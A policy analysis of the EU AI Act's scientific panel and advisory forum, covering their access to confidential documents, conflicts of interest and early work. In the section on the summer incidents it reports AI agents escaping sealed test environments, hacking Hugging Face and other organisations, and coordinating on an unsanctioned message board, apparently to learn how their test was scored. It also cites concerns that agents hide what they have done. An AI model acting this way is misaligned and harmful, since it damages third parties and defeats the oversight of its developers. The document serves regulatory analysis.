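The AI Office's own requests have the same limitation. Panel members contributed questions to the requests it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the panel regulation gives them no right to read the answers, because the requests did not follow a request for assistance from the panel. The AI Office can still brief them. According to the European Commission, it updated members on its first enforcement actions at their November 2026 meeting, but the panel regulation does not specify how much the office must tell them.

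The panel also cannot ask for a document it does not know exists. A register of serious incidents that all members could consult would help. It would only need to list the date, the model and the type of harm for each incident, and a rapporteur could then ask for the full report if she needed it. The register would reveal few trade secrets, although some entries might have to wait until the provider had fixed a security flaw.

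### The panel's other sources

Much of the panel's evidence will be public. Companies publish system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and the results of safety tests, and many publish versions of their safety frameworks. These documents can be detailed, but each company chooses what to include.

The AI Office faces a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The panel is even less able to verify such claims. Still, it can rely on a system card when a company reports something against its own interest, for instance that a model the Commission has not classified as posing systemic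 risk is as good at hacking as models it has.

Members can also do their own research. According to the text on the European Commission's page for Article 90, the panel may include in an alert information "gathered on its own initiative". Members can test any model that the public can use, and they can study an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, in far more depth. They cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. Perversely, the panel may therefore find it easiest to build a case against the companies most open about their models. Money also limits members' research, because the panel regulation provides for fees for requested tasks and for travel, but not for the cost of running large tests.

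The panel can also gather information through thematic hearings with stakeholders. It takes three members to propose a hearing, but the chair decides whether to ask the Secretariat to organise it. Attendance is voluntary, and a company that answers evasively at a hearing does not face the fine it would risk by misleading the Commission in reply to a formal request.

Hearings are more useful for learning from people outside the providers, such as independent testers or businesses that have suffered an AI-assisted attack. Whistleblowers are unlikely to take part, because participation is public.

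Panel members can see far more of a model if the Commission appoints them to evaluate it under Article 92(2). The July 2026 regulation lets the Commission appoint them directly, but it must find other experts through an open call or procurement procedure. Depending on the evaluation's purpose, evaluators may get access to the model's source code, its weights (its parameters) and the infrastructure that runs it. Their access can match that of the provider's employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

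A panel member in this role would know much more about the model than a rapporteur with a file of documents, but she would be working for the Commission and would have to keep what she learned confidential. The Commission must also consider whether the evaluation could compromise her independence in any panel task she already has, and take her off that task if so. This sensible safeguard could remove the best-informed member from the panel's work on a model. She would presumably still vote on an alert, though she could not fully explain that vote to her colleagues.

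The Commission does not have to choose panel members when it hires outside experts. In March, before the panel existed, The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including the AI evaluation organisation METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. The panel regulation does not entitle the panel to see the work that such contractors do for the Commission.

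### Whether more members should see more

There are good reasons to limit access. A provider's documents can contain unpublished methods that competitors would pay a lot for, and can describe weaknesses in a model's safeguards that criminals could exploit. Sixty part-time experts, most of them at universities, are hard to protect against a determined hacker. As a hypothetical example, suppose each reader had an independent 1% chance per year of leaking a document, through carelessness or a break-in. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 3% with three readers and about 45% with 60.

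A leak would also be harder to trace among 60 people, and the only sanction in the panel regulation is dismissal, which would do little to deter a member whose term is about to end. EU law obliges members to keep professional secrets even after they leave, but a former member who joins an AI company will still know what she has read. Finally, providers who expected leaks would probably volunteer less information and fight more of the Commission's requests, which would hurt the AI Office as well as the panel.

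The main drawback of the limits is that the panel will find it hard to notice what the AI Office has missed, because the Office's own officials decide whether the panel gets the evidence. If the panel has to rely on public information, its alerts will tend to be about things the AI Office could have read itself. Supporters of tripartism would go much further and give outside groups all the information the regulator has.

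There are also ways to reduce the risk of leaks without excluding 57 members. Under the July 2026 regulation, the outside experts who read a file for a provider must tell the Commission if they go to work for that provider or another company in the same markets within three years after the investigation ends. The panel regulation has no such rule for rapporteurs, who are required to be independent only during their term. Adding one would make it safer to let more members read the documents.

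It seems reasonable to let only three people read the full documents, at least until the panel has shown that it can keep secrets. The risk of leaks is a much weaker reason for not telling all 60 members that a serious incident has happened, or for making them vote without even a redacted summary. It doesn't justify denying a rapporteur to members who start their own alert, because the same number of people would read the documents.

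## How independent is the scientific panel?

The scientific panel is more independent of AI companies than of the European Commission. Members may not work for a provider of AI models or systems, and they must publicly declare their other interests. However, some belong to organisations that test models for those companies, which the rules do not clearly address. The Commission chose all 60 members, assigns their paid work and decides who gets a second term. Its AI Office receives the panel's alerts. But the Commission has no power to tell members what to conclude, or to dismiss them for disagreeing with it.

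### The ban on working for AI companies

Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation on the panel bars members, during their term, from any employment or contractual relationship with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models "which could affect" their independence, impartiality and objectivity.

That last clause could mean that harmless contracts are allowed, or it could explain why the ban exists. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) omits the clause and rules out all employees and contractors of any provider. Taken literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, because that is a contract with a provider, and every professor at a university that releases its own AI model. Allowing harmless contracts is therefore the more sensible reading, but it leaves officials to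 decide which contracts are harmless. A subscription clearly is, unlike a paid consultancy, but an agreement that gives a researcher early access to a model in return for her silence about it is harder to classify.

The ban has no waiting period, so someone could apply to the panel the day after leaving an AI company. Miles Brundage, one of the two American members, worked at OpenAI until 2024. A waiting period of several years would keep out people like him, who have seen from the inside how these companies make decisions. Excluding them seems worse than having no waiting period, provided that former employees disclose any remaining ties.

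### Declarations and conflict checks

Members disclose their ties in a declaration of interests, which they must update whenever their circumstances change. The form attached to the European Commission's call covers the previous five years of jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory roles, research support and expert testimony. It also covers patents and current investments worth more than €10,000 in a single company. Members must declare research support to their institution as well as to themselves, so a professor must declare a company's grant to her institute even if she has never taken the company's money herself. Members must also declare relevant interests of their spouse or registered partner, parents and children.

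A declared interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate. Officials have to judge whether a shareholding in an AI company, even a large one, creates a conflict, because it is neither employment nor a contract for work. They also check public information, such as the candidate's publications. If they find a conflict, they can reject the candidate or appoint her with restrictions. The restrictions can exclude her from certain meetings or drafting work, or require her to abstain from discussions and votes. The Commission must consider conflicts again each time it assigns a task.

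A qualified alert needs 31 votes however many members take part, so the more members have to abstain because of ties to a company, the harder it is to send an alert about its model. If ten of the 60 members had to abstain, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. Basing the threshold on only the members entitled to vote would solve this, but would probably require an amendment to the panel regulation. Until then, officials should preferably keep conflicted members out of the drafting but let them vote.

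The public can download the declarations from the European Commission's website, although the Commission asks search engines not to list them. More seriously, the panel regulation does not require officials to publish what they decide about a declared interest. Outsiders can learn that a member's institute had a grant from an AI company, but not whether she then had to stay away from a task. The Commission also does not name the members who contributed questions to its autumn 2026 requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them had ties to either company.

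The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) rejected this approach before the Commission had chosen any panel members. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators, and that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because they cannot be managed. It suggests that experts with conflicts could sit on the advisory forum if the Commission could not find enough experts without them. It also warns that providers could get decisions overturned in court if the panel were not objectively impartial, citing a March 2024 judgment in a pharmaceuticals case.

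The legal warning deserves attention, particularly when the Commission relies on the panel's advice for a final decision. It probably matters less for an alert, which only starts an inquiry where the AI Office can gather its own evidence. The demand to eliminate every conflict goes further than the AI Act. Article 68, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts, which implies that some will arise. ICCL replies that the EU and its member states fund excellent academics and can easily fill a panel with impartial ones. That is plausible for AI research in general, but less so for testing the most advanced models, where much of the experience is outside universities.

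### Where the members work

Most of the panel's members are academics, but some come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector, according to the European Commission. Ten members, a sixth of the total, are affiliated with ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Others come from particular fields where AI is applied. Matthias Samwald, for instance, works at a medical university, according to MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026).

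The University of Cambridge lists five panel members who belong or used to belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Three are current members of the centre, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The limit of three experts per country did not prevent this, because the five are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish. Colleagues who have worked together may share assumptions about which risks matter most, though their shared affiliation isn't a conflict of interest.

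Several members work for nonprofits that study severe risks from AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, announced the appointment of one of its research scientists in *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Anna Katariina Wisakanto works at CARMA, a similar organisation, where she studies how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI, according to her profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Anna Katariina Wisakanto*.

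A university post does not guarantee independence from AI companies. A professor whose laboratory relies on a company's grant may have more to lose by criticising that company than a nonprofit researcher funded by donations. The declarations are more informative than job titles because they cover an institution's funding as well as a member's own.

### Members who work for evaluation organisations

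Independence is hardest to judge for members whose employers test models in cooperation with the companies that make them. Hjalmar Wijk is chief scientist of METR, a nonprofit that studies which AI capabilities could cause a catastrophe and how to test for them, according to his staff page (METR, *Hjalmar Wijk*). Michael Chen, the other American member, has also worked for METR, helping AI developers design their safety policies. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

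Both organisations formed closer ties with the companies in autumn 2026. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

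Article 10 does not clearly exclude people who work for such organisations. A METR employee has a contract with METR, not with OpenAI, so on a literal reading she complies. If she worked inside Anthropic and had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company, she would have a contract with a provider, and officials would have to decide whether it could affect her independence. In either case she would have to declare her job. The form also covers "non-monetary support" to a member's research organisation, which arguably includes free access to a model.

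Suppose panel members start preparing an alert about an OpenAI model, and one of them works for METR. The alert could put at risk the cooperation from OpenAI that her employer needs to do its work. She may also know about a failed test that she has promised not to discuss. In that case she cannot fully explain a vote for the alert, and her colleagues may wrongly take a vote against it to mean that she has seen nothing worrying. If the alert instead concerns one of OpenAI's competitors, she could, as rapporteur, read the competitor's confidential documents while her employer is working with OpenAI.

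Her employer's interests could also push her to be too strict. The panel advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models, and stricter demands for outside testing would create more work for organisations like METR and Apollo Research. She might therefore be too gentle with one company and too demanding of the industry as a whole. Article 10 only covers ties to providers, so it does not address her employer's interest in more testing.

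There is still a strong case for having such people on the panel. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, argued that the panel "necessarily requires independent third-party evaluators", meaning people outside the leading companies who have uncovered the capabilities and risks of models. Kai Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament and took part in the AI Act negotiations, but wrote in a personal capacity. He accepts that the best experts often have ties to industry through grants, testing contracts or policy work, but thinks this need not be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

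His argument works well for votes, where a member with a conflict has one vote in 60, but not for tasks that a rapporteur does with two contributors, especially since only those three may read a provider's confidential documents. The fairest solution would be to let employees of evaluation organisations discuss and vote on any alert, but exclude them from these three roles when the task concerns a company their employer works with. They could still explain to the others how to design a test or interpret its results. The panel would lose little, because it has other members who can evaluate models.

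The AI Office is working on a standard that it could adapt for this purpose. In July 2026, it held a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on how to score the external evaluators that test the riskiest models. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, evaluators should be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. If the AI Office applied this test to the panel, it would check both who pays a member's employer and whether a company controls what that employer can see or when it can publish. Panel members from evaluation organisations should not help score their own employers.

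### How the Commission chose the members

The Commission had wide discretion over the selection, but it had to follow rules on nationality and gender. It had to appoint at least one expert from each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that the country had a qualified applicant and the panel could still cover the necessary fields. At least 48 of the 60 members had to come from these countries. The Commission also had to seek gender balance and prefer the candidate of the underrepresented gender when two were equally qualified.

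The European Commission's list of members shows 47 EU nationals, one Icelander, one Norwegian and 11 people from elsewhere. Every EU country has at least one member, but Liechtenstein has none. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each, the maximum.

Zenner criticised these quotas seven months before the appointments. The member states had to approve the panel regulation, and he says they used this power to press the Commission into accepting them. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions to the minimum. He also wanted members in their 20s and 30s who would do the work themselves, and warned against a panel of retirees.

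The minimum of one expert per country probably did less harm than he feared. It can have decided at most 16 of the 60 seats, because only 14 EU countries, Iceland and Norway have a single member. The other 13 EU countries have two or three each. The 16 single members may have been the best candidates anyway. The limit on experts from other countries may have done more harm, because the Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to them and much of the relevant expertise is in the United States and the United Kingdom.

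There is also a reasonable case for geographical balance. National authorities can ask the panel for help, and they may find it easier to work with someone who knows their language and legal system. A panel drawn from four or five large countries would also find it harder to win the trust of the other countries.

The quotas, however, are based on members' nationality, not on where they work. Wijk counts as Swedish and Mazeika as Lithuanian, although both work for American organisations. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who count as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. A member's nationality therefore reveals little about whose money or cooperation her work depends on.

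Governments may also have had some influence on which experts were chosen. Applicants could submit a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise, and Zenner urged the Commission not to trust national recommendations blindly. Article 68 gives appointed members some protection by forbidding them to seek or take instructions "from anyone" in their panel work, including their own governments, the Commission and companies.

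### How much control the Commission keeps

The Commission or its AI Office controls most decisions about the panel's membership and organisation.

| Decision | Who makes it | What members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing members | Commission | Nothing |
| Appointing the chair and vice-chair | Commission | Recommend candidates by majority vote |
| Assigning tasks | Commission, after consulting the chair | Express interest in a task |
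| Starting an alert | Members | Start whenever they want |
| Adopting the rules of procedure | Panel, in agreement with the Secretariat | Vote on the Secretariat's proposal |
| Handling conflicts of interest | Secretariat and AI Office | Declare their interests |
| Dismissing members | Commission or AI Office | Nothing |
| Renewing members' terms | Commission | Nothing |

The choice of chair matters because the chair advises on who gets each task and decides whether to ask for a hearing. The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel regulation doesn't expressly require the Commission to accept these nominations, but rejecting them would be embarrassing.

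Members are fairly well protected against dismissal. Under the panel regulation, the Commission can end a member's term if they resign, break the rules on independence or confidentiality, or breach the duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties. Criticising the AI Office is not a ground for dismissal. The Commission's call for experts adds a vaguer ground, that a member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the panel's discussions. Officials could abuse this ground to remove a difficult member, but a court would probably give more weight to the regulation, which does not include it.

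The panel's independence is less well protected when members' terms come up for renewal. The first terms end in 2028, and the panel regulation does not specify how the Commission should decide who stays on. The Commission could drop its most persistent critics without giving a reason. Members who want a second term therefore have a motive to avoid annoying officials, even if nobody threatens them. Limiting members to a single term of four or five years would remove that motive. The panel would lose experienced people when their terms ended, but the Commission could limit the disruption by replacing a third of the members at a time.

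The Secretariat gives the Commission influence over the panel's daily work. The Joint Research Centre helps run the Secretariat, which makes the panel less dependent on the AI Office but not on the Commission. Besides handling conflicts of interest, the Secretariat processes national authorities' requests for help and monitors whether members follow the rules of procedure and carry out their assigned tasks. Part-time experts need this support, and officials who know the AI Office's files can save them a lot of time.

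However, the officials who judge conflicts of interest may have their own reasons to exclude a member. Suppose a member has repeatedly complained that the AI Office is too slow to investigate a company, and her university has a small grant from one of that company's competitors. Officials could exclude her from work on the company because of the grant, and the panel regulation gives her no express right of appeal. The exclusion might be justified, but neither she nor the public could easily tell. Publishing a short reason for each exclusion would help. So would letting the chair or a few members without conflicts review disputed cases.

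### Who gets paid for an alert

Panel members are not paid for writing an alert on their own initiative unless the AI Office chooses to treat it as one of its own requests. Even then, under Article 9 of the European Commission's panel regulation, only members appointed as rapporteur or contributor are paid.

The AI Office could make such a request while the members are still writing the alert, by asking the panel to examine the model and having the Commission appoint those members to these roles. At most three of them could then be paid. If the Office instead waits for the alert and decides to act on it, the three members who advise on the measures can presumably be paid, but they may not be the ones who wrote it.

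If five members each spent two days a week on an alert for four weeks, they would do 40 days of unpaid work between them. Three colleagues who wrote an opinion on the same model at the AI Office's request would be paid. Members with limited time would have good reason to choose opinions over alerts, so the AI Office can influence what the panel works on without forbidding anything.

The lack of pay also affects who can write alerts. A professor with a secure salary and a flexible timetable may manage it, and so may someone whose nonprofit employer considers the work part of its mission and lets her do it in office hours. A member who lives on short contracts will find it much harder. Evaluation organisations could therefore have more influence over alerts than their share of the seats would suggest, because they can afford to lend their staff.

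Paying a fee for each alert would also have drawbacks, because it could encourage weak alerts and, if officials had to approve each payment, would make the panel more dependent on them. A flat yearly allowance for all 60 members would avoid both problems. At an illustrative €5,000 each, it would cost €300,000 a year, and members could divide their paid time between alerts and the AI Office's requests as they saw fit.

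## What has the scientific panel done so far?

The scientific panel has met three times since the European Commission appointed it in June 2026. It has supplied questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organisations that summer. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an opinion or a qualified alert from the panel. The Commission may soon open formal investigations into both companies, although lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that a company is still testing.

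### The year before the panel existed

The Commission opened its call for experts in June 2025, less than seven weeks before the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect, so the panel was bound to start late. In October, a month after applications closed, Zenner expected it to begin work in 2026. The Commission announced the members about seven and a half months later. That is a long wait for 60 part-time appointments, even though checking candidates for conflicts of interest and balancing nationalities must have taken time.

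The most important release in that period was probably Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted it in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. In the November open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups were more alarmed and named Mythos as the leader of a group of models that had acquired dangerous capabilities for cyberattacks.

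A panel could have helped the AI Office decide between these views and advised it on how to test such a model. The delay deprived the AI Office of this advice but not of a chance to enforce the Act, because neither alerts nor the Commission's enforcement powers were available yet. The delay also meant that the panel was less than two months old when the first major incident happened.

In her July 2026 *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, said the response to models that can hack had been immediate. She said the Commission had engaged with member states, AI providers, industry and international partners.

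### The summer incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. According to Stan, two models, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol, exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

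METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, running as copies of the models, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored their test, rather than stealing the answers. Early reports had said that the agents wanted to cheat.

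Anthropic disclosed a similar case, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The Hugging Face breach came days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes the breach as a real-world example of the kind of systemic risk the Act was meant to address. It also quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, calling the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". The breach would make a very suitable first case for the panel, whose members include specialists in both loss of control and cyberattacks.

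### The special meeting of 9 October

The panel held its first regular meeting remotely some time after the June appointments. It also held a special meeting on 9 October, which Virkkunen attended. According to the European Commission, the special meeting covered incidents of loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct or stop an AI system; monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

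In her opening remarks, Virkkunen told the panel that the AI Office had already sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered three topics. The first was security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The other two are presumably external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models, which she also mentioned in a speech in Dublin on 14 October.

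The public knows what the experts told Virkkunen only through the press. The main account is Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises. The experts warned that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models despite inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices. They worried that many incidents might go unreported, and said that more capable models tend to drift further from the objectives their designers set.

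On the day of the meeting, Virkkunen said publicly that the EU's existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The experts' warnings do not directly contradict this, because companies can have poor safety practices under good rules. But the AI Office will struggle to enforce even good rules if companies are not reporting incidents.

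### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

After the special meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information about the incidents. The European Commission says that the two companies had to answer questions about:

- every instance in which their models had breached containment;
- whether any of these incidents had affected the EU;
- what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

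The Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of an article by the news outlet Rapporteur.

The exact timing is unclear. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the incidents to October, while Uuk's newsletter of 24 November describes a request for additional information, so there may have been two rounds. The panel's questions must have been included in a request sent after 9 October, because the Commission says the panel contributed after the special meeting.

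Two of the topics match what the panel had discussed. Its experts had worried about unreported incidents, and the AI Office asked about every breach of containment, not just the ones in the news. Monitorability was on the agenda on 9 October, and the AI Office then asked the companies about it. This is weak evidence that the panel had some influence. Officials who had read about the Hugging Face breach could easily have thought of both questions themselves, and the AI Office was asking about containment before the special meeting.

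A list of the questions that the panel proposed, alongside those that the AI Office sent, would be better evidence because it would show whether officials had dropped the most awkward ones. The Commission has not published such a list. Publishing it during an inquiry could help the companies prepare their answers, but the Commission could publish it afterwards with little risk.

Even so, contributing questions gives the panel influence, because OpenAI can be fined for misleading answers, and academics can't usually put that much pressure on it.

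However, this influence depends on the AI Office wanting help, as it did here. It is not yet clear what would happen if the panel thought a model was dangerous and the AI Office disagreed, or if the panel criticised the AI Office's own work. There has been no public case of either in four months of enforcement.

### The November meeting and the panel's future work

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, in Brussels, with some members online. In the morning, the AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the priorities on which it needed scientific advice. It also invited members to propose topics for future work, "for discussion with the AI Office", according to the European Commission.

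In the afternoon, members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The last four largely match the risks that companies are already meant to assess under the Code of Practice. That is a sensible place to start, since the AI Office has to judge whether companies assess those risks properly, but it makes the panel less likely to uncover a danger that nobody has thought of in its first projects.

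The panel was therefore still planning its first projects almost six months into its 24-month term. That is slow, but understandable for 60 people with other jobs, especially when an emergency took up part of the autumn. The panel's chair and vice-chair also joined a meeting of the advisory forum on 16 November, and two days later the AI Board discussed cooperation with the leaders of the panel and the forum, Uuk reports.

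### Whether the panel has sent an alert

Neither the Commission's page on the panel nor its news item about the November meeting mentions a qualified alert. The press reports on the two companies attribute the AI Office's inquiries to the incidents and to the inadequate documents the companies had volunteered, not to an alert.

The panel could still have issued an alert that was not published, because the Commission's rules do not clearly require publication. If the AI Office had closed an alert within two weeks, outsiders might never have heard of it.

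A secret alert seems unlikely, however. At least 31 members would have had to agree on one within four months, and most of that time passed before they first met in person. The Commission also has a reason to mention an alert that led to action, since that would show the new system works. But in its news item, the Commission credits the panel with contributing questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the summer incidents themselves, and the AI Office had sent its first requests to providers before the panel's special meeting. An alert about either company would mostly have repeated what officials knew, so the lack of one does not show that the panel is timid. An alert about the same weakness at a company that had disclosed nothing would have been more useful, but members would have struggled to find the weakness without access to that company's test environment.

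### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8), which matters more here, exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exclusion. The European Commission has acknowledged that stakeholders need guidance on how the exemptions work in practice.

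Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped from a test. He also thought the Act's drafters never foresaw this problem.

An anonymous Commission official took a broader view in the same article, saying that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates globally and that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

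Scannell seems to have the better argument about a model that a company has never released. The exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market or put it into service, and an agent that breaks out of a test has not been supplied to anyone. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission's case much, because the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, not for accidents. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to have a law on laboratory safety, but it doesn't show that the AI Act is such a law.

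The Commission has a stronger case if the model was already on sale. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks from the "development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which this duty covers. Euronews says the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. But Stan identifies one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If EU customers could already use that model, OpenAI could hardly claim that it was testing it before release.

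The duty to notify the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities also supports its view. That duty can apply before the model is finished, because a company can often tell from its planned training compute that the model will qualify. So the Act evidently does not delay every duty until the day of release. But this is only weak support for a general power to police testing.

The Hugging Face breach took place in July, when providers already had duties under Article 55 but the Commission could not yet fine them. OpenAI could therefore argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid much of this argument by focusing on failures that continued after 2 August.

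The dispute determines when the panel can send an alert about an unreleased model. If a panel member learned that a laboratory was testing a powerful new model in an environment with a known security hole, an immediate alert could prevent an attack, but the AI Office could close the alert because the model would not yet meet the Act's definition. Under the Commission's interpretation, the panel could send an alert after the model had escaped and hacked a European hospital, but by then officials could already know about the attack from the news.

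This is a serious gap, because Article 90 is meant for risks that have not yet caused harm. Until a court or Commission guidance settles the question, the panel could base its alert on a released model from the same company, if it had evidence that testing that model posed a similar risk. Otherwise, the member could tell the AI Office informally. Officials could then raise the matter with the company but would have no clear power to make it fix the problem.

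### The UN panel's assessment

A separate United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published an assessment of the Hugging Face breach on 21 September 2026, 18 days before the EU panel held its special meeting. The UN General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members, according to the press release for the assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU panel.

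Bengio said researchers had long expected people to lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, it was capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He thought all three conditions were present in this incident. The UN panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not advancing as fast as capabilities. Its more serious concern was that the way companies now train agents can produce ones that form their own goals, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty about one as evidence that people can control these systems.

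The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also found that the challenge for regulators is moving from AI models to AI agents. The EU's system is poorly suited to this shift because an alert has to be about a model. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together and a test environment that failed to contain them. An alert about Sol could have described all of this, but Sol might have harmed nobody in an environment that contained it.

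The UN panel can publish its findings without UN review or approval, and its secretariat supports the scientific work without directing it. But its reports have to be non-prescriptive, and no regulator can fine a company for giving it misleading answers. The EU panel has helped to question OpenAI under threat of a fine, but has published nothing about what it thinks went wrong.

Some of this silence is justified, because a detailed public opinion from the EU panel could prejudge an investigation. The panel could still write a general paper on how to contain agents during tests without addressing whether OpenAI broke the law, and this would be useful to every laboratory. The AI Office could ask the panel for one as part of its planned work on loss of control.

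### The investigations and the AI Office's staff

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

Uuk reports that the civil society groups behind the open letter want the Commission to follow up its requests, if necessary, with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market.

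That would be a lot of work for the AI Office's evaluation unit, which had only 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan. Two investigations of companies with large legal departments could occupy much of the unit, which also has to supervise every other provider of general-purpose AI models.

The panel can relieve some of this pressure. If all 60 members worked one day a fortnight, they would add the equivalent of six full-time staff, or a sixth of the unit's staff. They would probably be most useful on narrow technical questions, such as whether OpenAI's test environment met the standards of the time. Even without an alert, the AI Office could ask the panel for an opinion on that question, or the Commission could appoint individual members to evaluate the models.

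## What can the advisory forum do, and whom does it represent?

The advisory forum can advise the European Commission and the AI Board on any part of the AI Act, but it probably needs a request from one of them before it can issue a formal opinion. It cannot send a qualified alert, obtain documents from AI companies or take part in enforcement decisions. Its members come from industry, civil society and academia, and about a fifth of them represent non-profit organisations. The forum has met twice since its appointment in June 2026. It elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only at the second meeting, in November.

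### What the forum can do

The forum's general task is to provide technical expertise, advise the AI Board and the Commission, and contribute to their work under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 67* page. Only some of its activities depend on a request.

| Activity | Who starts it |
|---|---|
| Writing opinions, recommendations and other contributions | The Commission or the AI Board, by asking |
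| Advising on requests for standards and on common specifications | The Commission, which must consult the forum |
| Setting up standing or temporary sub-groups | The forum |
| Inviting outside experts and stakeholders to meetings | The forum |
| Writing an annual report | The forum, which must produce one |

The forum must meet at least twice a year. Article 67 does not oblige the Commission to follow the forum's advice or reply to it. It also does not require anyone to publish the forum's opinions, although the annual report must be public, so the forum would be wise to repeat in the report any criticism of the AI Office it makes in an opinion.

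The forum has much less influence over enforcement than the scientific panel. If 31 panel members vote to send a qualified alert about a model, the AI Office has to evaluate it. If all 174 appointed forum members agreed that the same model was dangerous, the AI Office would not have to do anything. The forum also has no procedure for asking the Commission to get information from a provider, and no say in whether the Commission investigates or fines one.

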